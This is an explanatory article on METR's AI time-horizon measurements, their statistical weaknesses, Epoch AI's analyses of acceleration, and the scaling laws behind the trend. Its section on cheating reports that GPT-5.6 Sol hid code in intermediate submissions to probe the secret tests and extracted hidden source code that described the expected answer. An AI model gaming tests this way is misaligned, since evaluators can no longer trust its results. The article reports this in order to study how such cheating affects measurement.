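About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, so they might have been in a model's training data. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research problems. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one problem, from 25% to 100% on a second, from 25% to 86% on a third, and from 50% to 100% on a fourth.

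Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The model is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore thinks the scores are probably genuine and the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 would shrink from twofold to about 20%, assuming GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly six hours changed as little as most models' estimates did. Both versions of the analysis are reasonable, so the lead on the chart is weak evidence that progress suddenly sped up in early 2026.

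### Errors in the human times

Human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. If an expert estimates 8 hours, a factor of four puts the true length between 2 and 32 hours, and one estimate in five would be off by more than that.

Such errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely than others to have been lucky. This makes the strongest models' 50% horizons look too long. To test how much this matters, METR first treated every task recorded as longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The horizons of recent models fell by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't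 explain the long horizons.

In a second check, METR added random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to guess what the horizons would have been with perfectly accurate times. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, depending on the set of tasks and the exact fit. METR considers the method very uncertain and couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. The correction made little difference for models older than Opus 4.5.

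The main estimates for Opus 4.6 were:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |

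All of these fit inside the published confidence interval, though the last is right at the bottom of it.

At least one correction raises the estimates. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a person who works for ten hours and gives up has no effect on the recorded time, and the task looks easier than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR also mentions failed attempts in its note but leaves them for later work. For Opus 4.6, this correction could cancel much of the reduction from correcting for noisy times, so it isn't clear that METR's published figure is too high overall.

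ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the rest of the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. That is a small change for intervals that already span a factor of four or more. The choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty, as METR also concludes.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that doubling the length of a task always reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor, whether the length goes from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 hours to 6. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

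They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that never goes down. All the models share this curve, so it describes the tasks rather than any one model. In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than expected from its human time. This version allows for similar tasks being hard in similar ways, and for a model's repeated runs on the same task tending to have the same result, as GPT-5's did. The new estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

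The resulting curve is close to straight over most of its length, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a 30-minute task in METR's set is only slightly harder than a 2-minute one. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon across that whole range. Suppose a model passes 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon lies somewhere between the two. If its success rate rises by three percentage points on all tasks, the horizon jumps past 30 minutes, and if it falls by three points, the horizon drops below 2 minutes. (These percentages are invented.)

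GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes is inside the flat stretch of the curve, and o1's horizon of 40 minutes is just beyond it, so part of that tenfold increase may have been unusually easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a rise from 4 minutes to 15 may be "quite small indeed". The recent gains fall in the part of the curve where longer tasks get steadily harder, so this doesn't make them less impressive.

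Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that multiplying the horizon by the same factor always means the same gain in ability. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their statistical models never use release dates, so the method doesn't force horizons to rise over time.

### The edge of the task set

Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even with additional long tasks, the tasks were no longer long enough by May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

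Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks that take people 20 hours, and the set contains very few longer tasks. The model's success rate never falls to 50% within the set, so METR would have to extend the curve beyond the data. With β = 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at about 39 hours. If the model had passed 70% of the 20-hour tasks, the estimate would be about 82 hours. There are only a few 20-hour tasks, so success on a few more would double the estimated horizon.

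"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, consistent with a horizon of 20 hours or 60 hours, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview was on the earlier trend or well above it.

Cotra had anticipated the problem in March. By then, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run), either of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could create similar software tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of 2026.

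Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the people may fail. METR can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task takes, but those estimates are noisier than timed attempts.

### When a model cheats

Another weakness is that a measured horizon can depend heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, as METR (2026) reports for GPT-5.6 Sol in its summary of the evaluation in June. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

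METR can count those runs as failures, because the model didn't do the task as intended, or as passes, because the scoring program accepted the result. It can also leave them out, which assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others.

These choices can give very different horizons. Imagine ten runs on 16-hour tasks, with four honest passes, three honest failures and three cheats. The success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 57% if METR drops them and 70% if they count as passes. With β = 0.6, the 50% horizon comes out at about 8, 26 or 66 hours. (The runs are invented, but the formula is METR's.)

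None of the three is simply correct. A model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting cheats as passes rewards behavior that most users don't want. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have a different horizon with different instructions. METR can also adjust only for the cheating it detects.

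### METR's update of November 2026

METR had begun to use other kinds of tests before it updated the chart. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. A time horizon on software tasks can't show this by itself. One of the five tasks was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

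The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also focuses on AI research. It covers public models and supplements the time horizons with an index called MCI, which has its own statistical method.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same account, horizons are still doubling, roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so METR could not have measured such a horizon reliably with that older task set. "About a working week" is also a rounded, third-hand figure, so comparing it with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would not give a precise growth rate.

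The much longer tasks in the update help with the missing upper limit but don't remove the other sources of error. If most of the new human times are expert estimates, the figures in METR's March note suggest that about one in five could be wrong by more than a factor of four. A few tasks can also still raise or lower a model's estimated time horizon by many hours.

Some of the update's more open-ended tasks test judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist with an appointment at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

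When a computer can't check the work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI model. For example, someone might design a useful evaluation in a day, while a model that completes week-long programming jobs fails at it every time. If METR included that task, it would count as a failure at a one-day task and shorten the model's time horizon. Leaving it out would give a longer horizon that applies only to work a computer can check. The horizon therefore depends on which kinds of work METR includes.

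## Fitting a curve to the dates

A time horizon describes a single model. To get a growth rate from a series of them, METR does a second calculation, a regression: it plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With logarithms to base 2, the line is

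log₂ h = a + bt

where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the release date in days and *b* is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/b.

For example, METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 121 for o3 (April), 214 for GPT-5 (August) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). The base-2 logarithms are 5.9, 6.9, 7.7 and 8.3. The best-fitting line through them rises by 0.0083 a day, so the doubling time is about 120 days. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet it would be 158 days, and without Opus 4.5 it would be 95. With so few points, the first and last models largely determine the slope.

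### Published doubling times

METR has published doubling times for three periods and two sets of tasks. A LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the newer data with a different statistical model and got a similar doubling time.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, old tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
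| METR, new tasks, with old estimates before 2023 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | not given |
| METR, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| METR, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| METR, old tasks | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | not given |
| METR, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | not given |
| LessWrong reanalysis | new tasks only | 4.3 months | 3.7–5.1 months |
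| Newsroom America, on METR's earlier chart | not stated | about 4 months | not given |
| Faisal, relaying The Information | not stated | about 3.6 months | not given |

METR usually rounds the 196 days to seven months. Forecasts vary greatly with the choice of window. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 140 hours at the end of 2027, or three and a half working weeks. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 470 hours, and 89 days gives about 2,700, which is well over a working year. All three doubling times come from METR's table.

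A long window has more data, but if progress sped up partway through, the slope averages the old pace and the new one. A short window measures the recent pace but leaves few models in the fit. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that put recent growth at 10 times a year, says METR's original report already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, based on only six data points. The post's own figure of 3.5 months lies between a three-month trend, which it dates to 2025, and a four-month trend, which it dates to 2024–2025. These match METR's figures since 2024 and since 2023, respectively, so the post seems to have started both windows a year too late.

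A single release can change a trend fitted to only a few models. On METR's old tasks, a line through o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a doubling time of eight months, which looks like a return to the slow pace of earlier years. Adding Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after Codex-Max, cuts it to less than six months. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was above the trend line, and Lee warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

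Some readers saw a different trend in the 80% horizons. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw near-stagnation after GPT-4, then a steep climb, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly on the straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon had jumped. Some of the difference between the 50% and 80% results may have come from the software mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, since it pushed the strongest models' 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions.

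The choice of tasks also affects the slope. For models since 2023, METR's switch to the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. The line became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an early model, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the later GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

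### The acceleration of 2024

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also shows faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyzed the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, fitting two straight lines joined at each date. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024.

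If about 5 index points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, those rates mean the horizon doubled every seven months before the change and every four months after it. These doubling times are close to METR's figures for the long and short windows. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the time horizons themselves and found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much or when. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on random resamples of the data, two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the score penalised the extra parameters. Its 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace for the new pace, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Epoch AI compared the two-line model only with a single straight line, so the analysis couldn't distinguish a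 sudden change from a gradual one.

### Eight curves tested on later models

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In the formulas below, *y* is the measure and *t* is the number of years since the first model in the data.

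| Curve | Formula | How progress changes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Broken line | one line, with at most one bend | the pace may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | pace rises steadily |
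| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | pace grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can match past data closely just because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions, using expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to AI models released up to January 2024 and predicted the horizons of later models. It then added the later models to the data one at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions each time. Its main score was the typical error over the next six months, with extra weight on large errors.

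Epoch AI also checked whether each winning curve depended on a few data points. It repeated the comparison with one AI model removed at a time or, for daily data, with a tenth of the days removed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted among the best. Several accelerating curves qualified on individual measures.

The trend model that separates reasoning models from the others did best on the index, the time horizons and the mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. This doesn't prove that step-by-step reasoning caused the difference, because over the same few months companies also began to use more computing power when running models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

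On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also starts only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

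The test was better suited to finding acceleration than slowing. Epoch AI set up five of the eight formulas so that they couldn't show a slowdown, and only the broken line and the reasoning split could. A curve's accuracy six months ahead is also weak evidence that it will be right in 2030.

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated its separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models on its Capabilities Index. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line on the day OpenAI introduced o1-preview.

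That jump may explain why the earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the public had any reasoning models. The earlier method required the two trend lines to meet, and the reasoning line, extended backwards from September 2024 at the same slope, meets the non-reasoning line in early February. A method that allows a change in slope but no jump would therefore tend to date the acceleration too early.

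The best score on the index has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* (another model holds the record). The September trend, which Epoch AI fitted to records up to Claude Fable 5 in June, has a value of 168 for mid-November 2026 and reaches 173 in March 2027. The new record is above the trend but within the 90% prediction interval for mid-November (164 to 174), so it is weak evidence of a further speed-up.

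### Four curves that fit METR's data

The LessWrong reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, combines METR's two steps into one Bayesian model. It jointly estimates probability distributions for the AI models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random amount, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability.

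If ability grows in a straight line, horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic makes them grow faster than that. The power law can do either, but the data pushed it towards faster growth. The saturating curve is S-shaped, with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted METR's newer data about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ:

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
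|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

The 125-year mark comes from AI Futures' forecast of when AI could fully automate coding. The first three curves give dates for one-month tasks that fall within ten months of each other, but their dates for 125-year tasks are more than two and a half years apart. The intervals are too narrow, as the author says, because the model treats the human times as exact. They also leave out uncertainty about which curve is right. Under the saturating curve, AI almost never reaches either mark, so someone who gives that curve a one-in-four chance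 of being right should allow about a one-in-four chance that AI reaches neither.

These results seem to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that a single straight line predicted METR's horizons poorly. The main difference is the period covered. The reanalysis used only models tested on the newer tasks, and its author says that the well-known change of pace comes roughly where those data begin. A commenter from METR pointed out that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit all of it best. When the author added the older models, the four curves still scored about equally, but none fit a visible kink well. None of the four was a line that changes slope partway, and the author thought that one with a bend around o1 would fit METR's original chart better than a straight line.

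METR's record contains good evidence of one change of pace in 2024, but the period since then is too short to show whether the new trend is straight or curved. The author also tried a hyperbola, but fitting it to the data barely changed the initial assumption about when it becomes infinite.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It argues that an 80% horizon can mean two things. A "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which the model passes 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard.

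Suppose that a model has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on an average one-hour task. A third of one-hour tasks are average, a third have odds 20 times better and a third have odds 20 times worse. The model passes about 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is only 65%. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because success can't go above 100%. At 50% the effect disappears: the three success rates are 95%, 50% and 5%, which average 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

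METR originally reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than one minute. It gives a marginal horizon of about six minutes for the best models at the time. The author thought that METR's figures were typical horizons and that marginal horizons matter more in practice.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, so differences in difficulty among those tasks already make the curve shallower. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher compared METR's figure of 42 minutes with the reanalysis's figures of about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. If METR's figure were a typical horizon, it should have been closer to 110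 minutes.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but that model's 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks that nobody had timed, whose lengths experts had guessed. A wrong guess makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length, and the reanalysis counts this error as real variation in difficulty. The statistician's model treated timed and untimed tasks separately. How a model handles the guesses matters most for long tasks, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's newer set.

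The author withdrew the statement that METR's horizons were typical but didn't accept that they were marginal. The tenfold claim is doubtful because it relies on treating every expert's guess as correct. The choice of definition also affects a forecast much less than it affects a horizon. In the reanalysis, moving from the typical to the marginal definition delays the predicted date for one-month tasks at 80% success by 20 months on the linear curve, from February 2029 to October 2030, and by 11 months on the quadratic.

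### Which models count

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to models that set a record when they came out. This keeps small and cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it favours estimates that are too high by chance. When several equally good models come out together, the one with the largest upward error sets the record.

This upward error makes the slope too steep because it grows as more companies release strong models. A constant error would not change the slope. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest estimate among two equally good models will be about 0.3 doublings too high on average, and the highest among ten will be about 0.8 too high. If the field grows from two such models to ten in a year when true ability doubles three times, the records will show about 3.5 doublings, and the measured doubling time will be 3.4 months instead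 of 4. Horizon estimates that get noisier over time would also make the slope too steep.

Some records are also very small. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, although the uncertainty in such scores is usually several points. Each of these has the same weight in the regression as a large advance. Seven of the 13 reasoning records came out between October 2025 and June 2026, so the slope depends more on that period than on the year before it.

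Missing models can also affect a trend. When METR skips a release or measures it late, the next model on the chart may appear to be one large jump, even though part of the gain came with the missing model.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster on a chart of the best model available each day. Suppose companies' underlying ability rises by 14 index points a year. With one release a year, the best public model is six months old on average, so it is 7 points behind that ability. With a release every two months, it is one month old on average and about 1 point behind. During the change from one schedule to the other, the best public model gains almost 6 points on top of the underlying rise, even though the companies are improving no faster.

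To avoid this effect, Epoch AI also ran its comparison on data with a sloping line between one record and the next, instead of a flat score until the new model arrives. Another version used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in every version, so neither release schedules nor the focus on records seems to explain the 2024 acceleration.

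Unreleased models complicate more recent comparisons. Anthropic's technical report for Haiku 5.5 put the company's speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's later figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. If a fit uses public release dates for old models and earlier internal dates for new ones, the newest points shift left and the line gets steeper. Separately, METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

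In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Thezvi was always sceptical of that reading and thinks the internal models rule it out. Later public releases can test it. After a single jump, new records should stay a constant distance above the old trend line, but if the pace has risen, that gap should grow with each release.

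## Compute, algorithms and power laws behind the trend

Fitted curves show how fast capability has grown, but not why it should grow at a steady rate. The usual explanation starts with compute, the amount of calculation developers use to train and run a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Compute has grown exponentially for years, and models have improved with it in a fairly regular way.

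### The scaling law for loss

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how poor those predictions are, so lower is better. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with the power laws for language models. In its simplest form, the law is

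L = aC^(−α) + L₀

*L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. Researchers estimate *a* and α from smaller training runs. *L₀* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because the next word isn't always predictable. The rest is reducible.

Returns to compute are low when α is small. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much compute. But if compute grows fivefold each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by 5^(−0.05), or 0.923, each year, so it falls by about 8% a year for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. The power law in compute then produces an exponential decline over time, entirely because compute grows exponentially.

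### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Small improvements, such as a fall of 8% a year, matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ, and half of all runs get through ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error.

| Success rate per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 80% of runs survive |
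|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to its test score, but it halves the errors and doubles the length of task the model can complete. The next doubling takes a quarter of a point, to 99.75%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

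For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate per step must halve every seven months, a fall of about 70% a year. If it fell by only 8% a year, like the reducible loss in the example, the horizon would grow by about 8% a year. So the two formulas together don't produce METR's trend. Either models' errors on important steps fall much faster than their average loss, or most of the gain comes from something other than pre-training compute.

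### Testing long execution directly

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all of which had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

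All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do each step.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy dropped, even in larger models. They call this self-conditioning. Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, so a model that sees many earlier mistakes tends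 to make more.

Qwen3 models with reasoning didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped when models had to add up a long list in one go. Even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words without reasoning, but GPT-5 with reasoning could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

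This task is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing better on it is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. Their scoring also gives no credit for noticing and fixing mistakes, which is a large part of programming.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

The step formula assumes that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford explored this assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If it holds, an AI agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, but measured in the time a human would take to do the work. The half-life equals METR's 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long.

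Measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found they were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was about tenfold. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would if the risk of failure were constant. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

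Zhao objects that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours. Across both kinds, 55% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 21% of the survivors fail in the second. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. By the second hour, nearly all the hard tasks have already failed. (The half-lives are invented.)

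Repeated runs of the same task provide another test of whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the risk falls during a task, both shorter runs should succeed less often than the single longer one. In METR's older data, Zhao finds that both shorter runs succeeded more often for all five frontier models, which is evidence against a falling risk. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

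Zhao's test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm. The step formula is still a good explanation of why small gains in reliability matter, but it isn't a safe way to convert a time horizon into an error rate per step.

### From compute to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates compute directly to the time horizon, rather than through loss or individual steps. In its model, the horizon is proportional to (AC)^γ, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, or how much more a developer gets from the same compute with better methods.

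Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods at very different scales. At this value of γ, ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fit the data well over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

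In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon. Recent history fits this badly. Horizons began growing faster in 2024 without a matching change in the growth of training compute, and METR found that faster compute growth didn't explain Anthropic's more recent acceleration. The important change may have been in how developers used compute, which total training compute doesn't measure. AI systems that help with AI research could also raise *A* without extra compute, but the main model assumes this doesn't happen.

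### Reinforcement learning and inference

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and into running finished models (inference), especially with long chains of reasoning.

The scaling laws for RL usually predict a test score instead of a loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

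Here *R* is the success rate, *R₀* is its starting value and *A* is now the ceiling. *C_mid* is the RL compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most developers with limited compute stop training long before the plateau. It finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the same runs about as well as this curve. Both laws made reliable predictions for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but were less reliable in coding and planning. Predictions that extend only one doubling ahead are little help in finding the ceiling, and a better training method could start a new curve with a higher ceiling.

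Researchers disagree about how much compute further gains from RL will require. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

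Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because developers were using so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further RL scaling required large increases in total compute.

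Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure depends on a few points read from charts that don't give absolute compute figures. It also cites a newer RL method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as an older method's, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while RL was a small part of its budget.

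Between GPT-5's release and November 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 173, so the slowdown hadn't started by then. The scores don't show how much more the companies had to spend on RL to achieve this.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the available estimates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (last updated on 5 November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The efficiency estimate is from Whitfill and colleagues.

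| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4× |
| Electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, 2023–2025 | about 3× |
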